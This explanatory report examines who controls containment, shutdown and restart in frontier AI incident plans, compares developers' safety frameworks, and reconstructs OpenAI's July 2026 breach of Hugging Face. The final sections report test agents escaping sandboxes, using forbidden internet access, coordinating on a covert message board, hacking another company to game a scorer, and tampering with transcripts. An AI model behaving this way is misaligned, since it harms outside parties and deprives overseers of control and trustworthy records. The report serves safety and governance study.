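# Incident response plans for AI systems: who controls containment and when regulators take over

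## What an incident response plan has to settle

An incident response plan is a written procedure for detecting, containing, reporting and recovering from a harmful event. Computer security teams have worked from such plans for decades, and companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now write them for their models. Part of a plan lists the technical steps staff can take, such as blocking an account or cutting a machine off from the network. The rest sets out who declares an incident, who has the power to stop the system, who tells the authorities and who approves a restart.

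For the most capable general-purpose models, those decisions fall mostly to frontier developers, the few companies that train such models. It is still unsettled how much of that control they should keep and when a public authority should direct the response instead.

### What counts as an incident

The usual definition of an AI incident comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries that drafts common policy standards. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* defines an incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads, directly or indirectly, to actual harm. The OECD counts four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or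 the environment. An event that is only potentially harmful is an AI hazard.

Because the definition includes development, a model can cause an incident before any customer has used it. This matters for planning because responding to an incident with a released model is quite different from responding to a model that escapes during testing.

Problems with a deployed model usually come through users or through products that other firms have built on it. The developer can monitor the traffic and restrict access. A model in internal testing may have no customers to cut off. Testers sometimes lower its safeguards to measure what it can do, and rely on an isolated environment to contain it. If it escapes, the developer has to close network routes and revoke credentials, and the first people to notice may be outsiders whose systems it has entered. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents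 broke out of a test and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

### The stages of a response

AI developers took the basic sequence from computer security. A 2012 guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology sets out a cycle of preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and review. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), from the think tank the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, adapts that cycle to frontier models in four stages: preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up. The paper uses "deployment correction" to mean any restriction that a developer places on a model already in use. Each stage includes several decisions, which it helps to consider separately.

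The first stage is detection, for which the plan has to set the thresholds that trigger an alert. A developer can monitor a model's inputs and outputs, retest it periodically, and collect reports from users, researchers and the press. Some alerts will be false, and others will come from harmless known activity, such as the company's own security tests. Staff learn to ignore alerts if the thresholds are too low, and the company misses real incidents if they are too high.

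Somebody must then declare an incident and judge its severity. The decision normally passes from an analyst to the head of the security operations centre (the team that monitors the company's systems) and then to the chief information security officer. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which this escalation fails. In the early hours, a newly released model starts hijacking other users' requests to get itself more computing power. By 5 a.m. the team on duty has concluded that a hack is under way, but the security chief and the chief executive are asleep. The team leader consults the playbook and orders an emergency shutdown without further approval, which is possible only because the company granted the team leader that power in advance.

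Containment means keeping the harm from spreading. The 2023 framework offers a range of measures, from mild to drastic:

- restrictions on users, such as blocking named people or admitting only an approved list;
- limits on frequency, such as a cap on prompts per hour;
- restrictions on capabilities, such as filtering outputs or limiting how far the model can act on its own;
- restrictions on use, such as barring high-stakes applications or cutting off web browsing and other tools;
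- shutdown, which runs from removing the model from the market to powering off the machines, destroying the model, or banning its return until an independent review approves it.

*AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, adds some technical measures: isolating the servers that answer requests, freezing the pipelines through which customers retrain a model, and rolling back to an earlier version known to be safe.

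A plan also has to settle which of these a machine may trigger by itself. O'Brien and colleagues favour automation where a human would be too slow. Their example is a filter that blocks instructions for designing a new pathogen, because the damage may be done once the text reaches the user. They also want people to be able to act when no preset threshold has been crossed, since nobody will have foreseen every failure. Containment can also fail. If the pathogen design is already circulating, closing the user's account won't remove the copies, although tighter access may stop the next user from getting the same help.

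The plan has to treat shutdown as a separate decision because much of the harm falls on people outside the company. Products built on the model break, and in some industries people could die as a result. The plan therefore has to name the customers who get a fallback, which might be an older model, ordinary software or a human operator. Exempting some customers from the shutdown is also risky. In another of the 2023 scenarios, a company whose filters are failing considers keeping the model available to approved customers, then withdraws it from everyone because attackers could break into the approved accounts and continue misusing it.

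Notification means telling an authority or an affected party, and it can happen before the shutdown. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to alert government agencies as soon as the response starts, and to contact safety-critical customers before ordinary subscribers. Disclosure to the public is a separate choice, and it is sometimes better to delay it. Software firms often share a vulnerability privately with the vendors it affects, so that the vendors can fix it before attackers learn of it. Defenders sometimes even hold off blocking an intruder to study what the intruder wants. But a company can also use this discretion to avoid disclosing an incident.

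The investigation has to establish what caused the event and why earlier checks missed it. The plan must settle whether the company alone, outside auditors, or a state body like those that investigate air crashes will do this work. Gruetzemacher (2026) advises in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* that responders remove the threat before they relax containment, because otherwise they restore the conditions that existed before they acted. The framework is conceptual, and nobody has tried it in a real event. It is concerned with catastrophes, including a system that leaves dormant copies of itself on other devices, but the advice also applies to smaller incidents such as a stolen password.

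Restarting the model is the last decision and perhaps the easiest to neglect. O'Brien and colleagues ask for "an extremely high bar" before a model that has proved capable of catastrophic failure returns to service, with testing that ideally involves outsiders. They also note that service contracts can put pressure on developers to restart early. These contracts often promise a minimum percentage of uptime, so a developer that has not written in an exception for emergencies may owe its customers money for each day the model stays offline.

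### Four questions about any stop

In the 2023 framework, O'Brien and colleagues call on developers to define who has authority over each correction. They expressly decline to recommend how to divide that authority, but they give examples, such as the cord that any worker on Toyota's production line may pull to pause work.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Oren Perez (2026) argues that stopping a machine is as much an institutional practice as a technical one, and divides it into four questions. What can technically be stopped, how fast, and with what collateral damage? Who may stop it, and over whose objection? What evidence is enough to justify stopping it? Whose knowledge counts when people disagree about the danger?

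The red button beside an escalator is the simplest case. Pressing it stops the steps at once, which is generally safe. Anyone present may press it, seeing a person in trouble is evidence enough, and no expertise is needed. Even so, people press it when they shouldn't and fail to press it when they should. Early on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the foot of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston, and his shirt caught in the steps and tightened around his throat. Riders passed for more than twenty minutes, and nobody pressed the button. McCluskey died ten days later.

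The opposite error is a needless stop, which can throw riders off balance. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons because it feared pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after an escalator strangled a rider. Boston's authority responded to McCluskey's death with a campaign reminding people to use the buttons. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, it was stopped within about two minutes. The button had already been there when McCluskey died, so the rescue fits Perez's argument, though a single case is thin evidence.

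All four questions are harder to answer for an AI agent, a system that carries out long tasks by using software tools with little supervision. Perez identifies six places where someone might halt an agent: the model, its connections to tools, the server running the agent's program, the servers running the model, the processors underneath, and the power supply. Different firms often control these places. If the developer stops the model, other software may still carry out instructions it has already issued. If a customer cuts off one tool, the agent may find another. Halting the agent at any of the six places doesn't recall a message or payment it has already sent. The developer holds most of the evidence, and a capable system may be able to tamper with it. A company with a reliable off-switch has therefore answered only part of the first question and none of the other three.

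### Why the company starts with control

The case for letting the company act first is practical. The company has the logs of what the model did, the access needed to restrict it, and the staff who understand both. An official who took charge in the first hour would have to ask the company what was happening and then ask it to act. Serious damage can occur in that time. O'Brien and colleagues cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $440 million in under an hour in 2012 because of a software fault. Even Perez, who wants much stronger public powers, accepts that regulators cannot operate the controls themselves, and proposes that they order the firms that can operate them to act.

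The objection is that a company loses revenue when it stops its system, and it may also lose customers to a rival and face claims for breach of contract. A rival whose system has the same flaw may keep selling it. Delay postpones the company's losses, while much of the risk falls on people outside the company. Perez calls this a conundrum because the party best placed to evaluate a system has strong legal, financial and reputational interests in keeping it running.

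Companies do sometimes withdraw models unprompted. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016 because of its toxic output, and Meta took down Galactica, a model that made up facts, after three days. O'Brien and colleagues doubt that these cases are a good guide to the future, and they are probably right, since almost nobody had come to depend on either product. A developer also has a selfish reason to act early, because a visible disaster would hurt it more than an outage. But this incentive is weakest when the danger is uncertain, as it usually is during an incident. O'Brien and colleagues suggest, as one remedy, a mutual insurance club like those in shipping, which would cover part of a member's losses when it had to pull a model.

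The two arguments apply to different decisions. Speed and knowledge favour letting the company handle detection and the first steps of containment. The conflict of interest matters most when the company decides whether to call an event an incident, whom to tell, and when to switch the model back on. Only the first of these decisions has to be made in minutes. The practical case for company control does not require the company to judge alone whether its model is fit to return.

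### Models that nobody can recall

All of this assumes that the developer still controls access to the model. Anyone with enough hardware and a copy of the model's weights, the numbers set during training, can run it. Some developers publish their weights, which lets outsiders audit and adapt the model and reduces dependence on a few suppliers, but also ends most of the developer's role in incident response. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a developer that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor and limit its use, revoke access, update the safeguards and discontinue the model. It can do none of this to a downloaded copy, and it cannot recall weights that have been published or stolen. Whoever holds a copy can retrain it, remove its safety mechanisms and pass it on without the developer knowing. People have already modified thousands of open-weight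 text models specifically to disable their safeguards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026).

The developer of a published model can issue a corrected version, but it cannot make anyone install it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that no one can roll back every copy of such a model. It also puts the best closed models less than a year ahead of the best open ones on prominent benchmarks. If that gap holds, a dangerous capability that a company can contain today by closing accounts could appear within about a year in an open model that no one can withdraw.

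Some partial substitutes exist. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes fingerprints that help trace a modified model to its source, and warning systems through which developers share signs of misuse. These improve visibility but do not stop misuse. Cloud companies are a more promising point of control, because most large-scale AI runs on their machines. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a cloud provider could identify the customer behind a harmful deployment and shut the deployment down, even when the model is open. The provider could not shut down copies that people run on their own hardware.

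## What developers' written plans say about who decides

Most of what outsiders can learn about these decisions comes from safety frameworks, documents in which frontier developers describe how they manage severe risks. METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and twelve companies had published frameworks by late 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. California and the European Union have since included such documents in their rules for the largest developers.

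Companies write safety frameworks mainly to decide whether a model is safe enough to develop further or release. The frameworks give much less space to handling a model that is already doing harm, and sometimes only mention that a separate incident response plan exists.

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) on 17 April 2026, and Anthropic published version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 8 July. OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May, before the Hugging Face breach and the changes OpenAI made after it. OpenAI wrote this framework to meet legal requirements. The company's own approach to the most serious risks is still based on its older *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as OpenAI (2026) explained when it announced the new one.

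### Who holds the decision

Anthropic's plan is the clearest about who decides. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, "make the ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is good enough and what follows for training and release. The company publishes the assessment as a Risk Report every three to six months. Staff experts draft the report, colleagues criticise it, and the two officers approve it. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of the decision afterwards.

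Those two bodies get a vote only when the argument for going ahead depends heavily on "marginal risk", meaning that Anthropic's models add little to the danger rivals already create. In that case, both must approve the report. This check is sensible because almost any developer could make that argument about almost any model. But the whole procedure follows the schedule for publishing reports. O'Brien and colleagues imagined a model misbehaving at 5 a.m. while the chief executive slept, and Anthropic's policy gives nobody below the chief executive the power to act in that situation.

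OpenAI describes "response teams" that investigate incidents and, "if necessary, take action to mitigate and contain" them. It doesn't say who leads these teams or who may withdraw a model. The chapter on responsibility assigns legal compliance to two corporate entities, one for the United States and one for the EU, and refers readers to an appendix of the *Preparedness Framework* for more on how the company governs deployment.

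At Google DeepMind, an "appropriate governance function" decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable before the company releases a model. In its one-paragraph chapter on governance, the company writes that it has "clearly defined and allocated" responsibilities across the organisation, but it doesn't say who is responsible for what. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis by frontierrisk, calls the chapter thin, which seems fair.

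| Question | Anthropic, 8 July 2026 | OpenAI, 28 May 2026 | Google DeepMind, 17 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can pause or withdraw a model? | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide on development and deployment | Unnamed response teams contain incidents; silent on who may withdraw a model | An unnamed "governance function" approves deployment; silent on withdrawal |
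| Who advises? | Staff experts, internal critics, usually trusted outsiders | The Safety Advisory Group, an internal panel; outside experts at OpenAI's choice | Internal and external experts "as needed" |
| What may the board overrule? | It must approve a Risk Report that leans on marginal risk; otherwise silent | Silent; a board committee receives major changes to the framework | Silent |
| What triggers action? | Capability thresholds, read alongside rivals' progress | Risk tiers before release; for incidents, criteria in an unpublished plan | "Alert thresholds" in capability tests |
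| When does a government hear? | Silent on incidents | Within legal deadlines, once OpenAI judges an incident reportable | The company "aims to share" information if a model poses an unmitigated, material risk to public safety |
| Who approves a restart? | Silent | Silent | Silent |

The Anthropic column covers only the company's voluntary policy. Anthropic's public Frontier Compliance Framework, written in December 2025 for California's law, covers how the company responds to safety incidents.

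The last row is the most striking. Neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind says explicitly whether its rules for a first release also govern a return to service. OpenAI's rule is not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels until further safeguards bring that risk down. Google DeepMind sends important changes in a model's safety case (the structured argument that its risk is acceptable) back to the governance function. A model that has just caused an incident differs from a new one because its earlier safety argument has turned out to be wrong and customers are waiting for the model to return.

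### Triggers that come from tests

The usual trigger in a safety framework is a test result. The company describes a capability that would make a model dangerous, such as the ability to give someone with an undergraduate science degree serious help with a biological weapon. It tests for that capability and strengthens its safeguards if the model has it.

Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds designed to trigger before a model reaches a critical level. When a model crosses one, Google DeepMind follows a "response plan", which mostly consists of applying the security measures and safeguards described elsewhere in the document. If the model still looks far from the critical level, the plan may include changing the alert threshold.

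Meta and xAI have used the same type of trigger, according to *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), part of a comparison of AI companies by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from advanced technology. Meta had three levels, each with an action: release the model, don't release it, or stop development. The last applies when a model can "uniquely enable" at least one complete catastrophic scenario. "Stop development" is unusually blunt for this kind of document, but "uniquely" narrows it a great deal, because the level doesn't apply if people could carry out the same attack with another tool.

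xAI set numbers. Its models had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries about biological and chemical weapons. For loss of control, they had to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Numbers make it easy to see whether a company has crossed its own line. But a model could pass the honesty test comfortably and still break out of a test environment, and a benchmark score wouldn't tell the staff on duty what to do about it.

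A response team needs a trigger based on events, such as an agent reaching a machine it shouldn't have or a safeguard failing for many users at once. Somani, Friedman and colleagues at the policy institute RAND looked for such triggers in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025). They found no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should set off an emergency response, and no common approach to escalation among the companies' frameworks. They recommended that developers write well-defined escalation protocols and rehearse them regularly.

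The three texts from 2026 came after that finding, but it mostly still holds. OpenAI has gone furthest, listing the routes by which it might learn of an incident (automated monitoring, employees, users, regulators, the press) and referring to a procedure for deciding whether an event qualifies and how severe it is. It hasn't published the severity levels or what each one triggers.

The plans also cover internal testing weakly. Google DeepMind requires an acceptable level of misalignment risk, the risk that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend, for external deployment and "high-risk" internal deployment, but expressly exempts further development. OpenAI applies its risk process to models it has deployed externally, but only "in some cases" to internal ones. Neither document clearly covers a model being tested inside the company with its safeguards lowered, although the July breach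 began in that kind of test.

### Will, may and aim to

How much a framework binds the company depends on small differences in wording. Anthropic has the most elaborate commitments. It promises that it "will delay" development and deployment in two situations, both involving "highly capable" models. These are models that could replace Anthropic's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive cost, or that have helped to dramatically accelerate AI progress.

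In the first situation, Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, and it will delay until its own precautions are at least as good. Both promises depend on knowledge of other companies' private work, and Anthropic concedes that it often won't have enough information to tell whether either situation applies.

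The wording is less firm everywhere else. Anthropic "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer. If a rival adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up but "will not necessarily delay". After readers queried the wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, but the main doubt had been about when it must pause.

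The previous edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, version 2.2, in force from May 2025, was firmer on this point. If a model turned out to need stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company said it "will act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels", whatever its rivals were doing. The February 2026 rewrite separated what Anthropic will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and moved most of the demanding standards into the recommendations.

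OpenAI says it "will" gather the relevant information and report to authorities within the required deadlines, which the law already obliges it to do. It says it "may" hold a retrospective after an incident "if needed", which is its own choice. Google DeepMind's "aim to share" information is weaker than either, because a company can miss an aim without breaking a promise. Google DeepMind would also share the information only if it judged that doing so would help the safety of frontier AI. xAI had cited plans to add to its thresholds, but these commit it to nothing until it makes the additions.

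thezvi's widely read critique, *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, described the rewritten policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". That is close to right for decisions to pause, but too harsh on procedure, where Anthropic makes unconditional promises, such as publishing Risk Reports on schedule and protecting employees who report breaches of the policy. Those promises are easier to check and less burdensome to keep than a promise to pause.

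The law may encourage developers to word their commitments loosely. California can fine developers up to $1 million for violating their own frameworks, so writing "will" instead of "may" exposes a company to liability.

### Halting a model that is already running

Perez claims that no frontier developer's framework provides for halting a model already in operation. The 2026 texts from Anthropic and Google DeepMind support this claim. Anthropic's policy refers to pausing "deployment", which could include withdrawing a live model, but the surrounding passages are about whether to deploy a new one. Google DeepMind lists safeguards for live systems, such as acting against users' accounts and patching ways around a model's refusals. It also allows for revising its risk assessment after an incident, but it does not include taking the model offline.

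OpenAI's framework does not name a person or role with the power to order a model shut down, even though it counts the inability to "shut down a model" as a form of loss of control, one of its four categories of severe risk. OpenAI does give a team the job of containing incidents, which must sometimes involve acting on a running model. If containment counts as halting, the framework does assign that power, though not explicitly.

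The missing steps may be in unpublished documents. OpenAI refers to two of these: an AI Safety Incident Response Plan, with rules for triage, severity and escalation, and a Cybersecurity Incident Response Plan for some security events. OpenAI doesn't explain which plan would apply, or which team would lead, in an emergency that is both a safety and a security incident, such as an AI agent breaking into another company's servers.

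Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy promised internal safety procedures for incident scenarios, but the governance commitments in version 3.4 do not. Anthropic may not have abandoned the procedures, since its compliance framework now covers incidents, but it no longer promises them in the policy it presents as its view of best practice.

### How outsiders have graded the plans

The most detailed assessment comes from the research group SaferAI. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve companies' frameworks in December 2025 against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They grouped the criteria under identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. For each company and criterion, they recorded a score, supporting quotations, their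 reasoning and a suggested improvement.

The scores were low, with a median of 18%. Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere lowest at 8%. The researchers calculated that a company adopting the best practice found among the twelve on every criterion would score 54%.

The gap was widest in governance, which covers who decides and who checks the decision. Combining the best practices would earn a governance score of 75%, compared with a median of 20%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas some methods for analysing AI risk don't exist yet. If that is right, a company could fix much of the vagueness about decision rights by copying its peers, without waiting for new science.

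The twelve companies' median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero. Anthropic earned 75% for its Responsible Scaling Officer, while Microsoft, Cohere and G42, a technology group from the United Arab Emirates, got 25% each for mentioning a related role without describing it in detail. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit. Stelling and colleagues also found that most companies qualify major steps, such as pausing development, with phrases like "may consider" or "as appropriate", and that it is unclear who has the final say or a veto.

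The researchers graded documents, and a company may do more or less than it writes down. They scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and they acknowledge that scoring involves judgment. They also did the grading before any of the three 2026 texts appeared, including the rewrite of the highest-scoring policy. A low score mainly shows that an outsider can't predict from the text what the company would do, which is a problem in itself for customers and officials who have to plan around it.

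In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute looked at eight companies' plans for keeping control of their own models, a separate indicator more closely related to emergency response. It found no public plan at six, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI, and an early sketch without technical details at Google DeepMind.

The eighth company, the Chinese developer Z.ai, had no public plan either, but it described its arrangements in a survey response. It said it could roll a deployed model back to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours, and could restrict particular capabilities, such as web browsing, everywhere at once. It also reported that it had a written emergency plan with trigger thresholds, a named incident commander and a 24-hour duty roster, and that it had run at least one full live drill in the past year.

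Z.ai's answer covers most of what the American frameworks leave out. But it is the company's own account, unsupported by any published document, and gaps in other companies' entries in the indicator may only mean that they didn't volunteer the same details. Twelve hours is also a long time when an agent can copy itself or attack other systems in minutes. Still, the answer shows that a developer can describe its command structure in a few lines.

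### The case for discretion and secrecy

Anthropic's main reason for keeping its plans flexible is competition. It argues that if a careful company stops to add safeguards while others continue, the companies with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models. Google DeepMind similarly says that some of its safeguards would protect society only if every relevant developer adopted equivalent ones.

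The other reason is uncertainty. Anthropic argues that nobody can yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, or which safeguards will then be enough, and that its earlier lists of required controls proved too rigid. Its experience partly supports this. In the first year of its policy, Anthropic finished one round of tests three days late, reported that the extra time had produced better tests, and concluded that its rules needed more flexibility. A company that commits to a poor test may stop harmless models and pass dangerous ones.

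Both arguments are strongest for decisions about whether to train or release a new model, and weaker in an incident. A rival's progress is a poor reason to leave a malfunctioning model running, and uncertainty about future tests doesn't prevent a company from deciding today who is on call. Stelling and colleagues also warn that measuring risk against competitors could let standards slip across the industry, with each company pointing to the others.

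Developers can also use their discretion to be more cautious than the rules require. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The reason was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", and no particular incident prompted the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models and moved technical staff to security and safety work, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

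Amodei called six weeks substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Investors didn't seem to mind. Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% that day, though one day's trading is weak evidence about the cost of a pause. The episode shows that a company can slow down without an outside order. But much still depends on the company's own judgment, because Anthropic will extend the delay only if it is dissatisfied with its own progress by January. The decision was also much easier than withdrawing a product that customers depend on, because the public wasn't yet using the models.

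Anthropic lists four main grounds for removing material from its public Risk Reports: legal obligations, trade secrets, personal privacy, and public safety, where someone could use the information to cause harm. Google DeepMind sets similar conditions on what it would share even with governments. Some of this confidentiality is plainly justified, because an attacker who knew the exact level of activity that sets off an alarm could stay just below it.

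Anthropic tries to make up for the secrecy by acknowledging each redaction, giving at least 200 employees the full report, and promising an outside review if a report covers a highly capable model and omits something important. Those reviewers see the unredacted text and publish their criticisms. This arrangement suits a risk assessment that the company has months to write, but customers, cloud providers and public officials may have to act on an incident plan within hours, before a reviewer could confirm that it is sound.

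Developers have more reason to keep some parts of an incident plan secret than others. Detection thresholds, network details and the names of staff on duty could help an intruder. An intruder would gain very little from knowing the job titles of the person who may shut a model down and of whoever can overrule that person, or what evidence is required before a restart. Anthropic already publishes the titles of the two people who decide on its releases.

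## From first alarm to shutdown in OpenAI's July 2026 breach

OpenAI's staff had several chances to stop the test that led to the Hugging Face breach of July 2026. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives dates for most of them, so readers can follow the incident decision by decision.

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can attack flawed software. OpenAI ran it in sandboxes (isolated virtual computers without direct internet access) and switched off the filters that block hacking in its commercial products. Most of the activity in the intrusion came from an internal research model that was trained to be highly persistent and never meant for release. GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, played a smaller part. Both models ran as many separate agents, which OpenAI intended to work in isolation from one another.

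| Date (times in UTC) | Event | Distance from the first stop |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and cases of disallowed internet access | About 8 weeks before |
| 27 June | A monitoring alert reaches responders; on-call staff advise that the run need not stop | 22 days before |
| 5 July | Responders find that someone has administrator-level control of an internal service, and take it offline | 14 days before |
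| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resume | 12 days before |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems | 8 to 6 days before |
| 19 July, 12:03 | A new alert flags unusual account activity | 5 hours 34 minutes before |
| 19 July, 17:37 | Responders begin stopping ExploitGym runs | |
| 20 July | OpenAI links the activity to Hugging Face | 1 day after |
| 23 July | Staff report the research model's family shut down and its weights locked | 4 days after |
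| 25 July | OpenAI halts all training and use of the research model and its derivatives | 6 days after |
| 29 July | OpenAI finds and shuts down one more version | 10 days after |

### The sighting in late May

The message board began on 12 May, when an agent in a training run couldn't finish its task because a file was missing. It left a note in a shared internal service that supplied software packages, asking whether any other agent had the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own. By 26 May, agents had also reached the internet from environments where OpenAI had not allowed it. Around that time, an internal team noticed both the notes and the internet access.

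OpenAI has not named the team or said whom it told, and it is unclear whether the team could have stopped a run on its own authority. The people who led the response in July did not learn what the team knew. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the technical report, OpenAI acknowledges weaknesses in how it escalated early signs. One plausible reason is that the behaviour looked familiar. Models often earn credit in ways their trainers didn't intend, which researchers call reward hacking, and OpenAI describes fighting it as a constant effort, so a team that sees another case may treat it as a bug to fix.

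A written trigger could have spared the team from judging how dangerous the agent was. Staff can check the logs to see whether an agent has reached the internet from a run that forbids it. A plan could make that access enough reason to suspend the run and notify the head of security.

The missed escalation also mattered because a stop in late May would have come about two weeks before OpenAI began training the model that apparently led the attack. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the programmer Willison (2026) dates the start of that training to 11 June, based on a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The new, highly persistent model trained while the message board was available and could benefit from what earlier models had written there. OpenAI later found that serious unauthorised communication and attempts to probe the surrounding systems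 both increased over a training run that contributed to this model. In some cases the training rewarded the probing.

### The advice on 27 June

On Saturday 27 June, a security monitoring tool flagged scanning inside the research network. This time the alert went to incident responders, who traced the scanning to an ExploitGym run. They found that agents were using the package service as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff then advised that stopping the run "was not required".

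The word "advised" suggests that somebody else had the final say, but OpenAI hasn't said who, or what the reasons were. The nature of the test may have counted against stopping it, because ExploitGym asks agents to hack, and an agent scanning a network can look like it is doing its job. Some of these agents also run for days, so stopping them can waste work.

The responders did not know that agents had gained administrator access to the package service the day before. The agents kept that access until the service failed on 4 July. But the activity the responders did know about already went against the test's design, which was to keep agents apart and confined to their sandboxes.

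Since the breach, OpenAI has told responders to pause the activity behind a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders had confirmed that the 27 June alert was genuine, so they would have had to pause the run that day under this rule if the plan ranked the alert as severe.

The responders also had milder options than ending the run. Eight days later, OpenAI withdrew a password that all the agents shared and restricted the requests they could make to the package service. It could have taken either step on 27 June while the test continued. OpenAI's account mentions only the question of whether to stop. If the responders saw the choice that way too, a list of intermediate measures in their plan might have helped them more than a strict rule about shutdown.

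### A two-day stop and a restart

The agents used the package service so heavily that it failed late on 4 July. The next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes that pointed to an administrator-level compromise. They took the service offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt version was running early on 6 July, and OpenAI reported the flaw to the vendor the same day. Cyber evaluations resumed on 7 July.

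The responders closed the security hole, replaced the machine and told the vendor, which was a competent response to a hacked server. But the intruders were OpenAI's own models, and the company resumed running models on the same kind of task two days later.

According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for the 5 July response didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of agents communicating. But the internal team had seen the board in late May, and the on-call responders had identified it on 27 June. That information might have changed the decision to restart. The rebuild erased the board as a side effect.

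METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) records that OpenAI approved a restart on 7 July. Neither METR nor OpenAI identifies who approved it or what evidence that person asked for. In practice, the condition for restarting seems to have been that staff had fixed the known flaw. The earliest agents in METR's data started at about 21:00 that evening, and just after midnight an agent reached the public internet again. By the evening of 8 July, the agents had a new message board.

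The decision to restart the evaluations had the clearest consequences of any in the sequence, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were launched afterwards and would not have run if OpenAI had kept the evaluations off. Gruetzemacher's advice to remove the threat before relaxing containment applies closely here, since OpenAI had removed one route but had not corrected the behaviour that led the agents to it. A written restart condition could have required an explanation of why agents had taken over the service, and approval from someone with access to every earlier report about those agents. OpenAI probably could not have met that condition in two days.

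### Inside Hugging Face, 11–13 July

The agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production workers, which are servers that process users' datasets. They took full control of at least one production machine and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI did not respond to the attack during these three days because it didn't know about it. *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026) quotes an anonymous OpenAI employee who said models under evaluation ran on a separate system that the company did not monitor by default. OpenAI confirms that its chain-of-thought monitors, which check the reasoning a model writes out as it works, did not cover these tests. It says its current monitors would have paged security staff more than a day before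 the breach.

The comparison behind that claim may be too favourable, because OpenAI had improved its monitoring on exactly these kinds of behaviour for its review of the incident. A page also helps only if the person who receives it stops the run, which didn't happen on 27 June.

Most of the independent evidence about this period comes from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group. Two METR staff members and one Redwood researcher spent six days at OpenAI studying about 1,300 transcripts of agents' work. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board between 8 and 13 July and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Some agents acted as coordinators and assigned work to others.

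OpenAI's first public explanation, on 21 July, was that the models attacked Hugging Face to get test solutions from its database. METR found that they attacked the company mainly to learn how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. The agents could already produce the expected answers, but they believed the scorer would check how they had obtained them. OpenAI's version of the test contained no such check. Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026) describes the attack as an offshoot of the agents' larger effort to cheat.

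For a response team, the number of agents matters more than the motive. Agents shared passwords and techniques on the board, so stopping one run would have left hundreds of others with what it had found. Containment had to cover the board as well as the agents.

Responders also rely on logs, and METR found signs of tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of its set. Agents had made the record show one action while they carried out another. In every case METR found, the tampering was a small trial. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two findings are hard to reconcile unless the monitors read a different record from the transcripts METR received.

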